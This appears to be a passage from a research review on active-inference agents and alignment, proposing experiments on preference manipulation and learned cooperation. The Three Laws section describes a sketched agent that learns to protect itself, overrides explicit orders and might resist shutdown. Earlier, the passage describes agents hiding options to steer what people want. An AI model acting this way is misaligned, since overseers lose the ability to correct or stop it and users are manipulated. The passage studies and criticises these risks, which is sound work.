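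Researchers could compare an active-inference agent with an assistance-game agent by letting each one control which options a person sees. Both agents would have the same model of the person. Each participant would privately receive a different goal on each trial, and hiding options would make the participant easier to predict without saving any time. The researchers would record how many useful options each agent hides. In a second version, participants would choose freely among real snacks before, during and after several weeks with an agent. If their choices narrowed more than those of people using an ordinary menu, and stayed narrow afterward, the agent would probably have changed what they wanted.

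### From written goals to learned ones

In most of these simulations, the modellers wrote the agent's goals by hand. Anyone can find a maze agent's goals in its preferences, C, or the weight a Prisoner's Dilemma agent gives its partner in $\lambda$. In large neural networks, goals develop during training, and no single number specifies them. Friston and colleagues see explicit generative models as a safer alternative because people could query them and trace how they reached a conclusion.

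Writing such a model for everyday life would be an enormous task. Even for computer interfaces, Murray-Smith and colleagues list as obstacles the demands of modelling users, the difficulty of eliciting their preferences and the lack of suitable software. Planning far ahead with such a model would add to these demands.

Da Costa and colleagues therefore want agents to learn their models. They cite AXIOM, an active-inference program that learned to play arcade games within 10,000 steps. This is evidence that such a program can learn how objects behave, but a partner's goals are much harder to observe than the movement of a ball. A learned model may also be harder to interpret than one written by hand. A hidden state that seems to track the partner's goal during training might instead track something that usually accompanies it, such as which way the partner is facing.

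The agent's own goals could also change as it learns. For example, Da Costa and colleagues sketch a version of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics in which the designers specify only the first law, as a preference for low harm to people. The agent then learns to obey orders, because disobedience causes harm, and to protect itself, because it can't prevent harm if it no longer exists.

No simulation has tested this sketch, and the learned goals could conflict with what people want. Da Costa and colleagues say that such an agent would do what makes people better off even if they explicitly ordered otherwise. It would have a reason to resist a shutdown order if it judged, from its own inference about people's preferences, that shutting down would leave them worse off. The researchers suggest limiting what the agent can do until it understands people well enough. Someone would have to decide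 when it had reached that point, using evidence other than the agent's confidence.

Albarracin and colleagues plan to move their agents from the Prisoner's Dilemma to grid worlds where agents choose their partners, then to tasks that require communication, and later to continuous environments. They also want $\lambda$ to develop through experience instead of setting it by hand. This would let researchers study how an agent comes to care about a partner, but the choice of training tasks would be critical, because training cannot favour one value of $\lambda$ over another if the agent and its partner always succeed or fail together.

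An experiment could test whether cooperative tasks teach agents concern for their partners or only coordination. Researchers would train one group only on tasks with a shared reward, and another on a mixture that includes tasks where the agent must give something up to help its partner and is rewarded for doing so. Both groups would then meet new partners in new tasks where helping still requires giving something up, but the training signal is switched off. If only the second group helped, the shared-reward tasks would have taught only coordination. If neither did, the second group had probably learned to help only when it was rewarded. The researchers should also repeat the test with agents of increasing size and planning depth, because a more capable agent may be better at telling when helping still earns a reward.
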